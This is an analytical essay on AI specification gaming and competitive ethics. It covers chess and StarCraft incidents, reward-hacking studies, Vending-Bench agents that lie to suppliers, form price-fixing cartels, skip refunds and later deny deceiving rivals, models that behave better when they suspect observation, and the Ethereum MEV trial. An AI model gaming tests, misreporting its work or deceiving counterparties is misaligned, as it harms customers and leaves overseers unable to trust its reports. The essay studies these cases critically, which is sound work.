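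Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the testers wanted, not on whether Astra acted in good faith. They wanted to see Astra's own chess but saw Stockfish's instead. If they had wanted a system that beats a chess engine using whatever is on the computer, the same 19 wins would have been a success. What Astra understood still matters because it helps predict what the model will do when the instructions are clear.

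### Is it cheating if nobody said it was a match?

People had argued about this on an online forum after an earlier experiment in which some language models cheated when told to beat a strong chess program. One critic objected to calling it cheating, since altering a game is often acceptable. A programmer may set up a hopeless position to check that a chess program resigns, and a player may set up a winning one to practise finishing it off. Altering a game is cheating in a tournament, or while a friend is out of the room, because people in those situations take the result as a sign of skill.

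The critic thought the models had good reason to believe they were not in that kind of match. They had wide access to the computer, their instructions were simply to win, and they could probably tell they would lose if they played normally. A person locked in a room who could get out only by defeating a chess engine would hardly be cheating if they tampered with the game.

One of the experimenters agreed that the context matters but thought that this case was fairly clear. Chess has well-known rules that the models have learned, and most models didn't tamper with the game in the standard version of the test. The critic answered that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so a model can't use them to determine whether it faces a chess problem or a puzzle that happens to contain a chess game.

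That answer addresses the rules, but if the situation really looked like a puzzle, it is odd that only some models treated it as one. The models that didn't cheat may have read the situation differently, or they may never have found a way to tamper with the game. Another participant suggested that if newer and more capable models cheat less, the earlier ones were probably not showing superior insight into what the experimenters wanted. Astra is newer and more capable, and it used the engine every time, though in a different test.

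Another objection was that nobody had asked for this much charity in earlier cases. A well-known program in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. People generally call this specification gaming without implying that the program was malicious.

The critic replied with a story about landscapers whose customer points at some fallen branches and asks them to clear up the mess. If they also demolish a white gazebo that stands among the branches, there is something wrong with how they take instructions. But if they also clear away an unlabelled sculpture that the customer built out of twigs right next to the branches, the customer is just bad at giving instructions.

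In both versions the customer loses something that was meant to stay, so both fit the usual definition of specification gaming. But we can learn much about the landscapers only from the gazebo case. The two sides seem to have been arguing about different questions. The experimenter's defenders were right that gaming doesn't require a bad motive. The critic was also right that an exploit under vague instructions is poor evidence that a model is untrustworthy.

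Valentine's test is an intermediate case. Astra knew that its chess was being evaluated, which is more than the models in the earlier dispute were told, so it has less of an excuse than they did. But the test didn't specify what counted as "ability". Hoang's rewording in effect ruled out the exploit, and Astra mostly avoided it after that.

### A borrowed StarCraft program

Astra also got into trouble in StarSkirmish, a tournament in which language models write programs, or bots, that play StarCraft: Brood War. Its organiser, Kai McPheeters (2026), had explained in advance, in *StarSkirmish Bench* on 26 September, that it measures how strong a bot each model can write in one hour. The scale runs from 0 for the weakest demonstration bot to 100 for Stardust, the best bot written by a person.

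On Friday 2 October, during a live event, Astra's entry was struggling against its rivals. According to the games site Kotaku, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), Astra then downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and added it to its entry. McPheeters restored an earlier version of Astra's code so that the entry would not be "contaminated", and let it continue.

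Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that Astra then beat all the other high-level bots except Pluto, another bot written by a person. By Sunday McPheeters was asking on social media whether Astra could avoid a record of 0–1,000, presumably against Pluto, and two hours later he answered that it couldn't.

Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, treated the episode as the theft of a person's work, though fairly harmless on its own. The headlines about a frustrated model go further than the evidence. A model that was trying to field a strong bot and had internet access could have downloaded the strongest one available without being frustrated.

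The problem was that the contest existed to test what a model could write, and Nielsen had written Stardust. The play itself would have been proper, since Stardust makes legal moves and plays StarCraft well. Nor had Astra found a bug in the simulator or a flaw in the scoring. A games company that asked for the strongest bot it could get might have been delighted with Stardust, provided that Nielsen's licence allowed its use.

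It is harder to say how much borrowing is too much. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model the source code of three demonstration bots, a standard combat simulator and a map analyser, so models may build on other people's code. They may also play practice games against Stardust, and the amount of practice against the strongest bots was the best predictor of a model's score. A model can therefore spend its hour finding weaknesses in Stardust's play and writing a bot to exploit them. McPheeters wants to measure that skill, and a model that copies Stardust doesn't have to use it.

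Copying would also have changed the results greatly. Astra was the best model in this version, which McPheeters published on 15 October, but its bots won only 7 per cent of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. The models now have no web tools or other internet access, which makes copying impossible. A rule against copying would depend on how the model interpreted it.

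### How often models take shortcuts

These contests drew attention because something went wrong in them, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured it in eight settings outside games. In one, a model short of its sales quota can meet it by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and a crude check will accept an invented summary.

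Every leading model tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models all date from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

Clearer instructions helped less reliably than they did at chess. When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit, the average rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in coding tasks where one test required a wrong answer and a model could pass only by giving that answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues add that people who use these models for real work seldom know which exploit to forbid, which is close to what Long told Hoang.

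They also concede that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but argue that the intended behaviour must have been possible to work out, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate. This repeats the argument from the well-behaved models, which is stronger here because it draws on several different tasks.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a set of honeypots, which are tasks built to tempt a model into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate.

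peralice then took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a sentence at the start, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

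Fable 5.2 may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, in which case low rates in tests would make it look safer than it is in use. Some of peralice's other results suggest this. On a programming task whose scoring system was flawed but not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. In some of the honeypots, it also described its solutions inaccurately, so peralice at first mistook the graders' correct reports of cheating for errors.

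But the added sentence both announced an observer and made the purpose of the exercise clear, much as "own reasoning" did for Astra. A model that learns its conduct is being tested has reason to think the shortcut isn't wanted. To separate the two explanations, someone could tell the model that shortcuts defeat the purpose of the task, without mentioning any test, and see whether the rate falls as far. If it does, the model mainly needed to know the aim. It would be a much worse sign if only the mention of a test worked, because that would suggest the model avoids the shortcut only when it thinks it is being observed.

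### Whether permission changes what training teaches

All of these models received their instructions after training. Training itself seems to make shortcuts more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made one model from the other by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model with this extra training gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent.

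The effect was by far the largest in coding, a large part of these models' training, where the rate rose by an average of 301 per cent. But it also rose by 43 per cent in the other settings, so the habit appears to spread beyond the tasks on which the models learned it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that earned reward during training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training encourages.

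If rewarded exploits do spread, a model trained on competitive games could learn to treat people badly outside them. A model that learns poker gets rewarded for misleading people, and one that learns Diplomacy may get rewarded for breaking promises. Most people bluff at cards without becoming liars, presumably because they know the other players have agreed to it.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people, pretending to share its developers' aims, and trying to sabotage research code.

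They then changed one line of the instructions to tell the model that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, and repeated the training. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that the model learned to associate cheating with other misconduct from the text it was first trained on, so rewarding what it takes to be cheating strengthens the other misconduct too. They think permission weakens this association because the model has less reason to see itself as a cheat when it does something it was told was acceptable.

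Forbidding an exploit usually reduces it in a finished model. During training, though, if breaking the ban raises the model's score, the model gets practice in ignoring what people ask. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that making the exploit impossible also avoided the wider harm, so permitting the exploit is most useful when developers suspect they haven't closed every loophole.

Permitting an exploit doesn't fix the specification. The developers wanted a model that writes working programs, and a model that fools the tests in 99 per cent of cases hasn't learned to write them, whatever its instructions allowed. If McPheeters had announced that entrants could download other bots, Astra's use of Stardust would have been honest, but the contest still wouldn't have shown what Astra can write.

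The evidence also comes from coding, not games. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for bluffing at poker should pick up less general dishonesty than one rewarded for secretly using an engine in a test of its own chess, but MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test this. Their model read explicit permission at the start of each task, whereas poker players usually know without being told that they may bluff. A coding exploit also fools testing software rather than an opponent, who may be a person. And it isn't clear that a model allowed to bluff in a game would treat that permission as limited to the game if it later ran a business, where its competitors never agreed to play.

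## Markets, negotiations and other deployments

In 1968 the business writer Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that business is a game much like poker, so a bluff in a negotiation is no more a lie than a bluff at cards. If he was right, a model that learned to bluff at poker could do the same when it ran a company. But most games have four features that a market or another real setting may lack:

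- The players have agreed to enter, and they know what kind of contest it is.
- The stakes are bounded, so nobody can lose more than they put on the table.
- The game ends, and the players start level next time.
- The result costs outsiders nothing.

Libratus's poker match had all four features. Someone who buys a can of soda has not entered a contest with the seller, and a bankrupt shop does not have its money restored, as the poker players' chips were after each hand. Customers and employees can also lose from a deal they had no part in. The argument from consent therefore covers much less of what an agent might do in a market, and hard competition there needs another defence.

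### When competition excuses harm

Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) examines people whose roles seem to permit them to deceive or harm others, such as trial lawyers. One defence he considers is that the role changes what the act is, so a lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false is only advocating, not deceiving anyone. Applbaum replies that some acts, such as stealing a base in baseball, exist only within a practice, but people can deceive each other without any courts. A court's rules can add a new description of the act, but the old one remains true. He concludes that a role can't create a moral permission by itself, and that the practice has to be one we could justify to the people it harms.

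Joseph Heath's "An Adversarial Ethic for Business" (2007) tries to provide such a justification for markets. A firm that cuts its prices may ruin a rival, which would normally be a terrible thing to do to someone. Heath thinks the competition is worth having because it pushes prices towards costs and so benefits people outside the contest. This argument justifies self-interested conduct only between parties in a market, where competition restrains each of them, and not by managers towards employees inside a firm. In his wider work, Heath adds that firms should not profit from market failures, for example by polluting, hiding defects or forming cartels.

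Together these accounts suggest a rough test. An act that would otherwise be wrong is acceptable in a competition if the competition can be justified to the people it harms and the act is part of how the competition produces its benefits. Undercutting a rival's prices passes this test, but agreeing with the rival to keep prices high fails it, even if both firms are happy with the agreement.

There are good objections to this test. Every real market is imperfect, so a ban on profiting from imperfections might rule out much ordinary business. A firm that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. And a market can be efficient while leaving some people very badly off, which is a reason to doubt we could justify it to them. The first objection seems right about borderline cases, such as a seller who stays quiet about a cheaper shop next door, but it is a much weaker defense of lies and cartels.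 How much a firm loses by holding back is partly an empirical question, and some simulated businesses provide evidence on it.

### Rival vending machines

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score.

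The instructions make profit the main goal and add, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it made about $8,000 in the solo test, a record at the time. Claude World, a website about the model, reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought "exclusively from you", when it had also been ordering from others. It also made up competing quotes and avoided paying refunds, which it later listed among its successful strategies.

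In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism also reports that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

Selling chocolate at a high price to a rival who had run out was a hard bargain, but the rival knew the price and could refuse. The false directions deceived a competitor, which might be acceptable in the game Diplomacy but does not make a market work better. The cartel and the missing refunds took money from customers, who were not competing with anyone.

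The models that followed did not get steadily better or worse.

| Model (2026) | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | No false quotes found | Beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Fixed prices, though less often; no lies found | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Started every cartel in five Arena games | Finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
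| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Joined or proposed cartels in all six of its Arena games | About $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers | $8,094, behind GPT-6 Sol's $10,530 |

The July contest included a neat betrayal, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. The three models were all paying $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. In the Arena, customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine. If three sellers keep to the agreement and share the customers equally, each earns an average of

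$$\frac{2.15-1.50}{3}\approx 0.22$$

dollars per customer on the street. A seller that charges a cent less and attracts everyone earns $0.64, almost three times as much.

According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this contest, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. On Heath's account, the agreements were worse than the betrayals, because customers lost from the price floor and gained when a model broke it, though reports of the contest treat the broken deals as the scandal. The betrayals do show that the models would deceive a partner for profit, which would matter a great deal if the agreement had been honest.

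In September Andon Labs tested three newer models. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price.

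Lying evidently helped in some negotiations, but it wasn't necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest solo score of the models in that comparison, $15,515. GPT-5.5 also did well without lying. These results weaken the claim that a competitor has to cheat to keep up, but they don't measure how much a given model would lose by being honest, because these two models may have been better at business.

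### What an instruction to maximise profit permits

One could say that these models followed their instructions, which were to pursue a single measure of success. Andon Labs had clarified the scoring so that agents would know what to optimise. Different wording might well have changed the models' behaviour, as with Astra's borrowed chess engine.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of disobedience, but not against complaints from suppliers and customers. An employer can give up its own claims, for instance by telling an agent to take risks with its money, but it can't give up a supplier's claim to a truthful answer. A human manager who fixed prices could not defend it by producing a memo that said "whatever it takes", and in the United States could go to prison.

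Whether the cartels were also specification gaming depends on who set the task. The instructions cast the model as an agent of a company called Vendings and Stuff. A real company that wrote them would probably not want a criminal investigation, so a cartel would satisfy the literal objective while defeating the company's aim. If the company would have welcomed a cartel, forming one was not specification gaming, and only the customers have grounds to object. Andon Labs wanted to see how models behave under this pressure, so for it the cartels were useful findings, much as the Go adversary's wins were. However, they make the final balance a poorer measure of how well a model could run a lawful business.

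The models could often work out what a lawful business would want. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Ignorance of an unstated rule is a much weaker excuse here than in the chess test, where it was plausible.

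### If the model thinks nobody is real

Another possible excuse for the models is that the customers did not exist. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who robs a bank in a video game wrongs nobody, and neither does a model that knows it is playing such a game.

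However, this excuse is only as good as the model's evidence that its customers are simulated. If a well-calibrated model cheats customers whenever it is 95 per cent sure they are simulated, it will cheat real people in about 50 of every 1,000 such cases. The more harm an act would do, the more certain the model needs to be. A video game player can be certain that the game is simulated, because the player bought it and can switch it off, but a model can judge only from the text it is given.

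A model's belief also affects what we can infer from its behaviour. If it cheats in a simulation that it has recognised as one, that is poor evidence that it would cheat real customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that fixed prices after reasoning that the simulation allowed it. On another occasion it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules". It seems to have been considering what the software would punish, which may be very different from what would be punished outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than the gain.

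Suspicion can also make a model worse at the task. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the test includes dishonest suppliers and sudden closures, but real markets include them too.

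When Andon Labs moved to real businesses, it set written rules on some of the means agents could use. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a contest that began on 30 November, in which three models each ran five companies with real money. The rules banned unsolicited approaches to customers and required easy refunds. All 15 companies lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports average losses of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra came first without selling anything, while Fable 5.2 made 11 sales. Astra's low spending harmed nobody, but the ranking by profit rewarded it for doing almost no business.

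### Strong and weak negotiators

An agent can take advantage of a weaker one by bargaining better, without lying or breaking a rule. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured the size of this advantage. They had nine language models act as buyers and sellers, pairing each model with every other and with itself. The models bargained over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

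Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones to estimate how much money the difference in skill was worth. They compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 1 to 2 per cent higher |
| Strong | Weak | 7 to 14 per cent lower |

The seller's model affected the average discount far more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the discount by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, compared with 2.6 points for changing the buyer when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

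The table probably understates a weak seller's losses, because it gives them as percentages of the price rather than of the profit. If the goods cost the seller 80 per cent of the usual price, a price cut of 14 per cent removes about 70 per cent of the profit. But the average sale was worth more than a million dollars, so the figures mostly reflect houses and may not apply to headphones.

Some weak buyers failed their own users, whatever we think of the sellers. Their instructions told them not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. The seller then offered a price close to that budget, even if it was above the list price, and the buyer accepted. Qwen2.5-7B also broke its user's spending limit in about 12 per cent of cases.

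The sellers' conduct is harder to judge. Asking about a budget is an ordinary sales technique, and the sellers' users wanted high prices, so this was not specification gaming. Under Heath's account, hard bargaining is acceptable partly because a customer can go elsewhere, but each buyer in this experiment faced a single seller. Unlike a losing chess player, who can see how the loss happened, the person who pays may also not know that their agent is weak or that it has disclosed their budget.

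All nine models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer elementary mistakes. But models still differ in skill, and the latest isn't always the better negotiator. Andon Labs found in May 2026 that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.

### Competing for an audience

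Two sellers who never deal with each other can still compete for the same customers. In this kind of contest, a seller can exploit a weakness in the customers, while the rival only loses the sale.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win such contests. A model read a real product description and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, said which pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. They did the same with campaign statements by political candidates and with social media posts about news articles. They used another model to flag false or misleading claims, and people checked the accuracy of its flags.

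The table gives results for the more successful of two training methods. That method also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about each message. An untrained model would win half of its contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with flagged claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
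| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one example, a pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, so these claims violated a stated aim while helping, or at least not hurting, the score the models were trained on. The audience saw only the competing messages and could not check them against the source.

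El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Those two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

The idea of a bargain, in which a model succeeds by being dishonest, also fits some of these results better than others. Llama's share of wins in sales contests rose by 5.9 points. Unless the checking model missed many false claims, the additional flagged pitches would explain only about 0.3 of those points, even if every one had turned a loss into a win. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing or from persuasion that didn't count as false. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. Qwen's social media posts fit the idea best, since their false claims nearly tripled and their gain in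 wins was the largest.

The improvement in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. An audience's approval is a proxy for what a truthful seller wants, much as damage points were a proxy for winning in StarCraft. Customers benefit from competition between sellers only if the claims they compare are true, so a false pitch fails Heath's test even though it affects the rival in the same way a better pitch would.

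### The case of the Ethereum trading bots

A criminal case in New York raises the question of whether outwitting a program can be fraud. American prosecutors accuse two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million from automated traders in April 2023 on Ethereum, a public network that records cryptocurrency transactions in blocks. Computers called validators take turns proposing the next block, and the order of the transactions inside it can be worth a lot of money. If a bot detects that someone is about to make a large purchase, it can buy first and sell as soon as that purchase pushes up the price. Traders call the profit available from such ordering maximal extractable value, or MEV.

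According to the indictment, the brothers turned this tactic against the bots. They announced purchases of thinly traded tokens as bait, and the bots bought those tokens first. One of the brothers' validators was due to propose the block. MEV-Boost, the software that supplies validators with ready-made blocks, is meant to hide a block's contents until the validator commits to it with a digital signature. The brothers allegedly sent a false signature, saw the contents early, and replaced their bait purchases with sales of the same tokens, which left the bots holding tokens that were almost worthless.

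According to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, prosecutors at the trial called the scheme a "bait and switch" by people posing as honest validators. The defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball" and argued that the brothers had used the system as its designers built it.

Stealing a base is harmless because it exists only as a move in a game that both teams agreed to play. Applbaum's distinction shows that the baseball comparison assumes the same of the false signature, which may be a move within Ethereum but may also be an ordinary false statement that someone relied on. The defence is more persuasive about the bait, because the bots were looking for purchases to exploit, their owners had chosen a market full of such tricks, and the bait worked through the bots' own decisions. The signature worked on the software that kept the blocks secret, so it was closer to Phil Ivey's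 handling of the croupier than to a bluff.

It seems to matter less that the immediate victim was a program. Although a bot has no beliefs to deceive, people own the money it trades with and rely on the information it receives. American law already bans "spoofing" in futures markets, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Many of the traders misled by such orders are algorithms.

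Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury could not agree in three days of deliberation. DL News reported that the lawyers had clashed over the brothers' state of mind, because prosecutors argued that a conviction did not require proof that the two men knew they were breaking the law. Within days the government asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025).

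The charges were still unresolved when the two sides returned to court in early 2026. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, Patrick Looby, told Clarke that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of the block. He relied on the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed millions from a trading service called Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. The judge in that case acquitted Eisenberg of fraud, partly because he had exploited a flaw in the service's design and no terms of use forbade it. Looby said that Ethereum and MEV-Boost have no terms of service either. Clarke asked him about the "slashing penalty", a deduction that Ethereum makes from a validator's deposit for certain kinds of misconduct, which the brothers had incurred. If the penalty marks a prohibition, the system had a rule against what they did even without terms of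 service. The defence would need to show that the penalty was closer to a cost validators may choose to accept, as players do when they foul deliberately.
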